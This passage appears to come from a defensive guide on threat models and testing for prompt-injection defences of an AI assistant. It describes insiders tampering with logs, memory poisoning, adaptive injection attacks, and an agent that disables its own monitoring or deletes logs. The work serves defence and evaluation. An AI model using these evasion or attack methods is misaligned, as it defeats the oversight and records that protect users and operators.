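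The attacker's caution helps the defence only while the company keeps monitoring. If the company stopped monitoring because its staff seemed too cautious to attack, they would no longer have a reason to be cautious.

### Who has a reason to hold back

A colleague who edits Dana's payment tracker could lose their job and a reference, and might face prosecution. Their login also links each attempt to them. But Aumann and Lindell note that people weigh the risk of detection against what they could gain, and a million-dollar payment might be worth more to someone than their job.

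An attacker using a disposable e-mail address loses only the address if detected. Someone with a stolen password has somewhat more to lose, because detection would end their access, but suspicion would fall first on the employee whose password it was. The thief might read documents quietly for weeks and then stop being careful once there is a large payment to divert.

An employee's reason to hold back can also disappear in minutes. The Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges* (2026) describes twin brothers, Sohaib and Muneeb Akhter, who deleted about 96 databases in the few hours after a US government contractor fired them both in an online meeting in February 2025. TechSpot reports that the deletions began within minutes, and draws the lesson that access should be cut off as soon as someone leaves. According to an earlier Justice Department statement on the indictment,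 about a minute after deleting one database, Muneeb Akhter asked an AI tool how to clear system logs. If that is true, he started thinking about detection only after he had done damage.

An insider who controls the logs can avoid notice without making fewer attempts. *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2023) describes such a case. Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer, used his administrative access to download gigabytes of his employer's data. He changed the company's log retention policies and altered the names of session files to make colleagues look responsible. He then joined the team repairing the damage while posing as an anonymous hacker to demand a ransom of about $1.9 million.

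Sharp earned nearly $250,000 a year, so he had a good job to lose, although he was interviewing for another when he began the theft. He tampered with the evidence to avoid detection. A company can't count on fear of detection to limit an attacker who can do that.

### The case for excluding root access

Every defence depends on its trusted base. Suppose Dana's company wants a policy check that survives an attacker who can replace any software in the pipeline. The attacker could replace the check with a program that permits everything and reports no problems. The company could add a second program to inspect the check, but the attacker could replace that too. More inspectors don't help unless there is one the attacker can't change, and the defence then has to assume that this one is sound.

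Cryptographers make a similar exclusion. Even Kerckhoffs's principle assumes the enemy lacks the key, and nobody considers a cipher broken because someone with the key can read the messages.

Excluding root access also lets researchers compare defences. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) protects an assistant's memory from an attack in which the assistant reads planted text, summarises it and saves the summary as its own note. The system signs every memory and records which earlier entries influenced it. It refuses a sensitive action if the memories behind that action trace back strongly enough to an outside source.

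Ouyang and Hou assume an attacker who knows the whole design but cannot alter the program that runs the assistant or read the signing keys. They tested three kinds of memory attack in a simulation without live language models. Signatures alone stopped one kind, and adding tracing stopped all three. An attacker with the keys could have signed false memories and defeated both versions of the defence, so a test against that attacker would not have shown that tracing helps.

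A designer who excludes root access should still test against repeated attempts. Ouyang and Hou's attacker follows a fixed sequence of texts, and they leave for future work attackers who probe the system and adjust. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a colleague who revises a line in the payment tracker every day.

Other designers set similar limits on the attacker. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which describes an input filter, assumes the attacker has the source code and detection thresholds but excludes attacks that subvert the operator. Patchwork's *Threat Model*, written for a small tool that audits AI agents, states that the tool protects against log tampering by a "non-root user". These statements are useful because a company can check them against its own systems.

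### When a deployment makes the assumption false

A company that installs a defence may accidentally give attackers the root access that the designer assumed they lacked. If Dana's company kept its prompts, rules and logs in one database, a single flaw like the one CodeWall reported in Lilli would expose all three to an outsider without a password.

The assistant itself may have too much access, for example to the folder that contains its rules. Patchwork lists an agent that disables its own monitoring or deletes its logs as a threat, so it runs the monitoring in a separate process.

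Tests can also start after the initial compromise, which is the most important step. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) assumes that the attacker cannot modify the model or the software around it. Yet some of its scenarios begin with something harmful already in place, such as a forged authorisation in the agent's memory, and the evaluation does not cover how it got there. This is a reasonable way to study the effects of a poisoned memory, but a company that relies on the results still has to ask whether an attacker who could tamper with the memory could also change the security rules in the same way.

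Backups raise the same problem. Matsuoka points out that an attack does more damage when the accounts that can delete data can also change backups or recovery settings. Restoring the system may then fail or bring back the malicious instruction. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list logging abuse and preventing rollback among the typical attacks by insiders and operators.

### Root access as control over components

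It is more useful to ask which components an attacker can change than whether the attacker is an administrator. Let *C*(*a*) be the set of components that attacker *a* can change, either directly or by first changing something else, and let *B* be a defence's trusted base. The defence can rely on its trusted base against that attacker only if

*C*(*a*) ∩ *B* = ∅,

that is, only if the attacker can change nothing in it.

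Suppose the IT team stores the assistant's rules in a folder that everyone in accounts can edit. A junior employee in accounts then has root access to the policy check, regardless of their official role. The company's e-mail administrator may have no direct access to the rules. But if the person who maintains the rules can reset their password by e-mail, the administrator can take over that person's account and change the rules. Companies easily miss such indirect routes because no single list of permissions shows them.

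The same person can have complete control over one system and none over another. According to RAND, someone who steals a model's parameters can run the model without restrictions or monitoring, at a cost RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. Nothing in the developer's pipeline limits the stolen copy, but the thief still can't change any cell in Dana's tracker.

Zingg and colleagues draw a related distinction between a malicious insider at a model developer and a developer that is itself the adversary. The insider has to get past code review, data audits, access restrictions and pre-release tests. An adversarial developer controls the data, the training process and the released model, and it runs the checks that would catch an insider, so those checks are no use against it.

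### Ways to make the assumption more nearly true

Conventional security offers several ways to keep an attacker out of the trusted base. The simplest is to require two people to approve a change. Tenable's *Dual Authorization* reproduces a control from NIST's catalogue that requires two authorised people to approve moving or deleting audit records. Dana's company could apply the same requirement to the assistant's rules, so that one stolen password would no longer be enough to change them.

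If one of the two approvers is the attacker, however, only the other can catch the problem, and that person may approve the change without reading it. Two-person approval also fails if the approvers collude, if one person can use both accounts, or if someone bypasses the process, as happened with Grok's system prompt.

A company can also give control of the logs to people who don't run the rest of the system. CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users*, also reproduced from NIST's catalogue, explains that people with privileged access may interfere with an audit of their own activity or modify its records. If a different administrator had controlled log retention at his company, Sharp could not have changed it alone. He might still have been able to implicate colleagues, because a separately held log can contain a false session name.

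Separate administrators don't help much if a third person can reset both their passwords. The administrators also have to actually be different people, so a company with one IT employee would need to hire a second person or an outside firm.

Keeping the logs on another system protects them further. NIST's reason, given in STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components*, is that a compromise of the audited system should not also compromise the records. Open Security Architecture lists a stronger option from the same NIST catalogue, write-once storage enforced by hardware.

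Cryptography can make later changes visible. In a hash chain, the software computes a short fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *eᵢ*),

where *eᵢ* is the new entry and *H* is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so someone outside the company has to keep a recent fingerprint for comparison.

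A short proof can be enough to check a long log. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work by Crosby and Wallach, who arranged the fingerprints in a tree and needed 3 KB of proof for a log of 80 million events. Public logs of website certificates use similar trees, and their proofs can also show that the log's keeper hasn't split it into conflicting versions.

These methods protect what the log already contains. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording what AI agents do, describes a scheme by Schneier and Kelsey that prevents an attacker from secretly altering entries made before a machine was compromised. But an attacker who controls the software that writes the log can omit later entries or falsify them, for example by recording the correct account number while the assistant enters a false one. Numbered entries sent at regular intervals would reveal a gap, but not a false record.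 An append-only log also doesn't stop a payment, so someone has to read it in time to intervene.

Hardware attestation is meant to show which software wrote the log. A signature alone can't show this. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, explains that someone could disable a safety filter on the machine and the assistant's software would still produce a complete, correctly signed record of its actions. The signature proves that the software held the right key, but not that the company had approved that software.

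With attestation, a security chip records a fingerprint of each component as the machine starts. A separate verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprints. The verifier then compares the fingerprints with the expected values. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing a signature made before the machine changed. Sokolov's proposal adds the fingerprint of an agent's action record to what the chip signs, which ties the record to the state of the machine.

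In a small test, Sokolov's verifier accepted an unchanged system, flagged one with a different model fingerprint, and rejected a reused signature and a forged action record. The test emulated the chip in software and used a stand-in fingerprint instead of measuring a real model. It therefore shows that the steps work together, but not that real hardware would withstand an attack.

Sokolov acknowledges that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it", because the company must now trust the chip's manufacturer and the verifier. Attestation also covers only what someone has arranged to measure. If the assistant loads its rules from a database after starting, an attacker could change the rules without affecting the recorded fingerprints. An approved machine running approved software can also still make an unauthorised payment.

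### Four defences at each grade of access

Suppose an attacker wants to replace a supplier's bank details in Dana's tracker. The table shows whether the assumptions behind each of four defences still hold at each grade of access. A defence can fail even when its assumptions hold, for example when a filter misclassifies unfamiliar wording.

The input filter here scans only text from outside the company. The filter with a secret scans everything the assistant retrieves, including shared documents, and relies on a hidden string like the one in Data Sentinel. The external policy check has a permanent rule against changing bank details.

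| Grade of access | Input filter | Filter with a secret | External policy check | Batch-level monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger who publishes text | Holds, but a rehearsed text may pass | Holds, but a text may pass without revealing the secret | Holds | Lost if the attempts can't be linked |
| Ordinary user | Lost for typed requests, which it doesn't scan | Lost for typed requests, which it doesn't scan | Holds | Holds, because a login links the attempts |
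| Employee who can edit shared documents | Lost, because it doesn't scan the tracker | Holds for the tracker if the secret hasn't leaked | Holds for the assistant's actions, but not for the employee's own edits | Holds, but a few careful revisions may escape notice |
| Operator | Lost | Lost, because the operator can read the secret and edit the system prompt | Holds if the operator can't edit the rules | Lost if one change to the prompt is enough |
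| Administrator of checks and logs (root) | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The assumption is not justified for either filter when an ordinary user types the malicious request directly. If the company also scanned typed requests, the assumption would be justified for both filters at that grade. It would then fail for the input filter at the next grade, where an employee can put instructions in the tracker, but would hold for the filter with a secret until the grade where the attacker is the operator.

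The hidden string may leak before then. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to treat prompts as configuration that someone may recover, not as secure storage, and the string is in a prompt. Using a new string for each check would make an old leak useless, but it would not help against an operator, who can put an instruction in the system prompt, which the filter never inspects.

The policy check remains justified longest, but the employee's case shows how narrow its protection is. An employee with permission to edit the tracker can enter a false account number without using the assistant. The check only prevents the employee from using the assistant to do something they couldn't do alone. To protect the payment itself, the company needs a control on the tracker or at the bank.

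Monitoring can work better against an attacker with more access. It may be useless against a stranger who uses a new address for every e-mail, yet work fairly well against a colleague with a named login. It stops working again when an operator, with still more access, needs only one change, because there is no series of attempts to detect. A company that ranked attackers only by access and tested monitoring against a colleague could wrongly conclude that it would also catch the stranger.

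### When the assumption is justified

A company can reasonably assume that the attacker lacks root access if it can list every component in the trusted base and everyone who can change each one, including through password resets, backups and the assistant's own tools. The assumption also requires that none of the attackers the defence is meant to stop are on that list. Changes to the trusted base should leave a record that the person making them can't alter, because permissions change and the list will eventually be out of date.

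A defence needs no further condition to assume that nobody has noticed the attacker, since this only makes the test harder. It may assume that the attacker will hold back only if the company can connect attempts to a person who has something to lose, and that person expects monitoring and cannot tamper with it. Even then, the assumption applies only while the person values their job more than a successful attack, and it is a poor basis for protecting a payment that nobody can reverse.

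Assuming that an attacker lacks root access does little to strengthen a defence if the attacker can reach the trusted base as easily as whatever it protects. For example, it doesn't help much to move the rules from the assistant's folder to a database if the assistant has the database password, or to send logs to another firm if the same administrator can delete them there.

Moving the problem can still be worthwhile if the new location is safer and independent of the old one. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over the account that maintains the rules and a 2% chance of taking over a second account that must approve changes. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is 0.04%. If both accounts use the same password, it stays at 2%. (These figures are invented, and real accounts at one company are rarely fully independent.)

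If one person in IT controls every component of the assistant, no defence inside the pipeline can keep that person out. The company can still ask its bank to require a manager's approval before paying a new account. The IT employee could then rewrite every rule the assistant follows but would still need that approval, unless they could also take over the manager's login.

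## How to test a defence against a stated attacker

Once a company has described the attacker a defence should stop, it can turn that description into rules for a test. The table lists the rules for a stranger who e-mails Dana.

| What the attacker has | Rule for the testers | Setting for the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Write access | Place text only where the attacker could place it | The body of an e-mail, among Dana's real messages |
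| Feedback | See only what the attacker would see | Any automatic reply |
| Attempt budget | Stop after as many attempts as the attacker could make | 50 e-mails |
| Knowledge | Read only what the attacker could have read | The defence's full design, but not Dana's request that day |
| Insider access | Edit only the components the attacker could edit | None |

Ma and colleagues required each of their injections to work across several different requests, because someone who plants text usually doesn't know what the user will ask. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) gave their attacking program the user's exact request and let it read the agent's tool calls and replies after every attempt. They call this threat model deliberately permissive and say their success rates don't estimate the risk from real attackers.

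A permissive test, which gives the testers more feedback than the stranger would have, is most useful when the defence passes it. If the testers fail, the stranger would probably fail too. If they succeed, the company learns less, because they may have needed the extra feedback.

The attempt budget needs two numbers, one for attempts on the target and one for computation. Damianakis and Psounis compared attacking programs on the same open model, Qwen3.6-35B, giving each the same amount of computation. Their own program made up to 529 short attempts per scenario and succeeded in 43% of scenarios. PIMiner used far more computation on each attempt, made at most 32 per scenario, and succeeded in 57%. A stranger who expects to be blocked after a few dozen e-mails would therefore choose PIMiner. However, PIMiner had practised on this model before the comparison.

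For insider access, testers should start from a real employee's login, which may reveal indirect routes that a written list of permissions misses.

### CAISI's red-team exercise

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute ran an exercise that is a good model for the attack side of such a test, raising the attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%. The testers developed their attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, then measured them on held-out tasks.

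An attacker who revises a text against one request may end up with wording that works only for that request. Held-out tasks show whether the attack still works on requests the attacker hasn't seen. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments.

CAISI held out the users' tasks but doesn't describe holding out the attacker's goals, so the result is weaker evidence about goals the testers hadn't practised. If CAISI chose the strongest attack by its score on the held-out tasks, the 81% figure is also slightly too high, and scoring that attack on a third set of tasks would have corrected this. CAISI doesn't report how many attempts the testers made while developing the attacks. The target is two years old, so the method is now more useful than the percentages.

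### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a defence stops all *n* attempts in a test. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper 95% bound on *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 failed attempts, the chance of success could still be 3/300, or 1%, per attempt. An attacker with that chance has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

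The upper bound on an attacker's chance of success within *k* attempts is 1 − 0.05^(*k*/*n*), where *n* is the number of attempts the testers made, so the bound depends only on the ratio *k*/*n*.

| Clean attempts in the test | Bound for one attempt | Bound within 10 attempts | Bound within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
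| 6,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

If testers make only as many attempts as the attacker can and none succeeds, the attacker could still have up to a 95% chance of success. To lower that upper bound to about 5%, testers need to make roughly 60 times as many attempts as the attacker can.

The attempts also have to be independent. If testers run 10 scenarios 30 times each, the 300 attempts still cover only 10 scenarios. The attack could work every time in 26% of similar scenarios, and the test would still have a 5% chance of including none of them.

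The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. This is a strong result, but attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of scenarios (the 95% upper bound), and that bound holds only if the 129 are a random sample of what people use browser agents for.

These bounds apply only to the kind of attack tested. In the formula, *p* is the success rate of texts from the same source as the testers' texts. A better attacker writes different texts with a different *p*, and the test puts no bound on that *p*, however many of the testers' attempts fail.

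Damianakis and Psounis report that AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in 10.4% of 949 scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B, while an attacking program trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 42.6% on its first attempt. The fixed attack's rate has a sampling error of only about two percentage points if the scenarios are independent, but it is far too low as an estimate of the trained attacker's success.

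Even an adaptive attacker can miss a weakness. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use one specific technique, that figure fell to 36%. The first attacker's search evidently hadn't fully exploited that technique.

Damianakis and Psounis recommend reporting how many different techniques succeeded as well as how often attacks succeeded. Their program succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques in their catalogue, while none of three rivals succeeded with more than 22. The trained attacker broke about twice as many scenarios as their program, but over 99% of its successes included a false claim of authority. A developer who fixed only that weakness might see the success rate collapse even though many other weaknesses remained. Damianakis and Psounis compiled the catalogue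 themselves, and dividing up the techniques differently could change the counts.

### Errors that make a defence look better than it is

Testing each scenario only once is probably the easiest error to correct. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6%, a much larger rise than CAISI found with 25 attempts.

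An average success rate across several malicious tasks can hide the most harmful ones. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, and warns against ignoring the theft of a user's files just because it rarely succeeded.

Automated judges can introduce errors. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking program found that repeating a phrase many times earned a high score, because models tend to echo repeated text. That score gave almost no information about the defence. The team checked all its reported attacks by hand, and in the public contest human judges settled appeals when the automatic check had failed.

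Where possible, testers should check directly whether an attack succeeded instead of asking a model to judge. For Dana's assistant, ordinary software can look for a copy of a contract in the attacker's mailbox. A person still has to check for successes the software misses, such as an answer that paraphrases the contract.

A low success rate can also mean that the target couldn't have carried out the harmful task. Narisetty and colleagues found no successful attacks on AgentDojo's office tasks, even without a defence. They found that the planted text had reached the model, and that the model could complete three of the six harmful tasks when asked directly. But it didn't act on the text when the user wanted only an answer, so the office tasks couldn't show whether the defence worked.

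Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked nearly perfect because they had been tested only with attacks that existed before the defence. A new attack isn't necessarily stronger, though. The adaptive attack on Progent did worse than the standard attack, so testers should run both and report the higher success rate.

Damianakis and Psounis took injections that had worked on an undefended agent and replayed them against the same agent with each of three defences. 7.7% worked again with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. They call these rates lower bounds because they hadn't adapted the injections to any of the defences.

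In the same test, the defences lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. Without this measurement, a defence that refused every request would look perfect. *AgentSecBench* (2026) exposes this problem by pairing each attacked task with a version that keeps the user's instruction but removes the malicious part. It also tests every defence against the same attacks, so none can look better merely because it faced easier ones. It doesn't cover adaptive attackers who use several turns.

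Percentages can also exaggerate small differences. Damianakis and Psounis report that their program's success rate on Claude Haiku 5.5 was 20% to 50% higher than its rivals'. It broke six scenarios, and the rivals broke four or five.

### A reporting template

In the example below, the attacker is a colleague who can edit the payment tracker. The colleague can already enter a false account number there without the assistant, so the example tests whether the colleague can use the assistant to obtain a contract that only Dana can open. The defence is a filter that scans shared documents and a rule that the assistant can send e-mail only within the company. All the figures are invented.

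| Item to report | Entry for Dana's assistant |
|---|---|
| Goal | Obtain a confidential contract |
| Write access | Any cell in the payment tracker |
| Insider access | An ordinary employee login; no access to the memory, system prompt, rules or logs |
| Knowledge | Full design of the filter and the rule, but not Dana's exact requests |
| Feedback | Full replies in the colleague's own sessions; from Dana's sessions, only whether a contract arrives |
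| Attempt budget | 200 rehearsals in the colleague's own sessions, then up to 20 revisions of the text in the tracker per request |
| Attackers | Two people for a week each, and one search program |
| Tasks | Attacks developed on 30 of Dana's usual requests and tested on 60 others |
| Check for success | Software searches everything the colleague can open; a person reviews each success and a sample of failures |
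| Success on the first attempt | 0 of 60 requests |
| Success within 20 attempts | 3 of 60 requests (upper 95% bound: 12%) |
| Same test without the defence | 18 of 60 requests within 20 attempts |
| Harmful task requested directly by Dana | Completed in 58 of 60 trials |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 52 of 60 without the defence, 47 of 60 with it |
| Not tested | An operator, two colleagues working together, attacks spread over several months |

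The first-attempt result alone would give an upper bound of about 5%, and the company might have stopped there. Suppose the assistant sent the contract to the colleague's own address in all three later successes. The rule permits that because the address is inside the company. More work on the filter might reduce such attacks, but a better rule would let the assistant attach a file only if every recipient can already open it. The testers should then repeat the whole test, because attacks developed against the old rule would be a poor test of the new one.

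Narisetty and colleagues would add two items, the number of times the assistant asks for approval and the amount of computing the defence uses. They would also have testers try to deceive the person who grants approval. Nobody approves individual messages in Dana's example, so there are no requests to count, but the count would matter if the new rule let her make exceptions.

### Current system cards and official guidance

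Developers publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat, the card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports attack success rates by number of attempts, by the kind of system the model controls, and with and without safeguards. With 200 attempts allowed, safeguards reduced the attack success rate on graphical interfaces from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. A company choosing between those two uses could not have seen this difference in a single figure for the model.

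The cards are harder to compare with one another. According to another VentureBeat article, the Claude Opus 4.5 card reports attack success over campaigns of up to 200 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5 card reports resistance to jailbreaks. A buyer can't rank the two models from those numbers.

A shared benchmark helps with this. On the benchmark where Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, Schneier on Security reports 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Damianakis and Psounis say that Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. If the Opus 5 figures come from such a replay, they describe an attacker who tries 15 known texts rather than one who revises a text 15 times. In its card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic warns, "Fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security".

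Developers also run adaptive tests. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that Google runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Anthropic uses adaptive attackers to test coding and computer use.

Official guidance covers parts of the template. CAISI, part of NIST, recommends continuing to improve shared tests, adapting attacks to the system, reporting each malicious task separately, and allowing several attempts. These recommendations don't cover ordinary tasks or insider access. The UK AI Security Institute's report on defeating filters states both feedback and attempt budget, so it is a good example for those parts.

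None of these figures covers an attack by a colleague who edits a shared document. Dana's company can use developers' results to choose a model that resists strangers, and use its own testing time on the colleague's attack. No developer can test that attack for the company, because the result depends on who can edit the tracker and on the rules the company has written.
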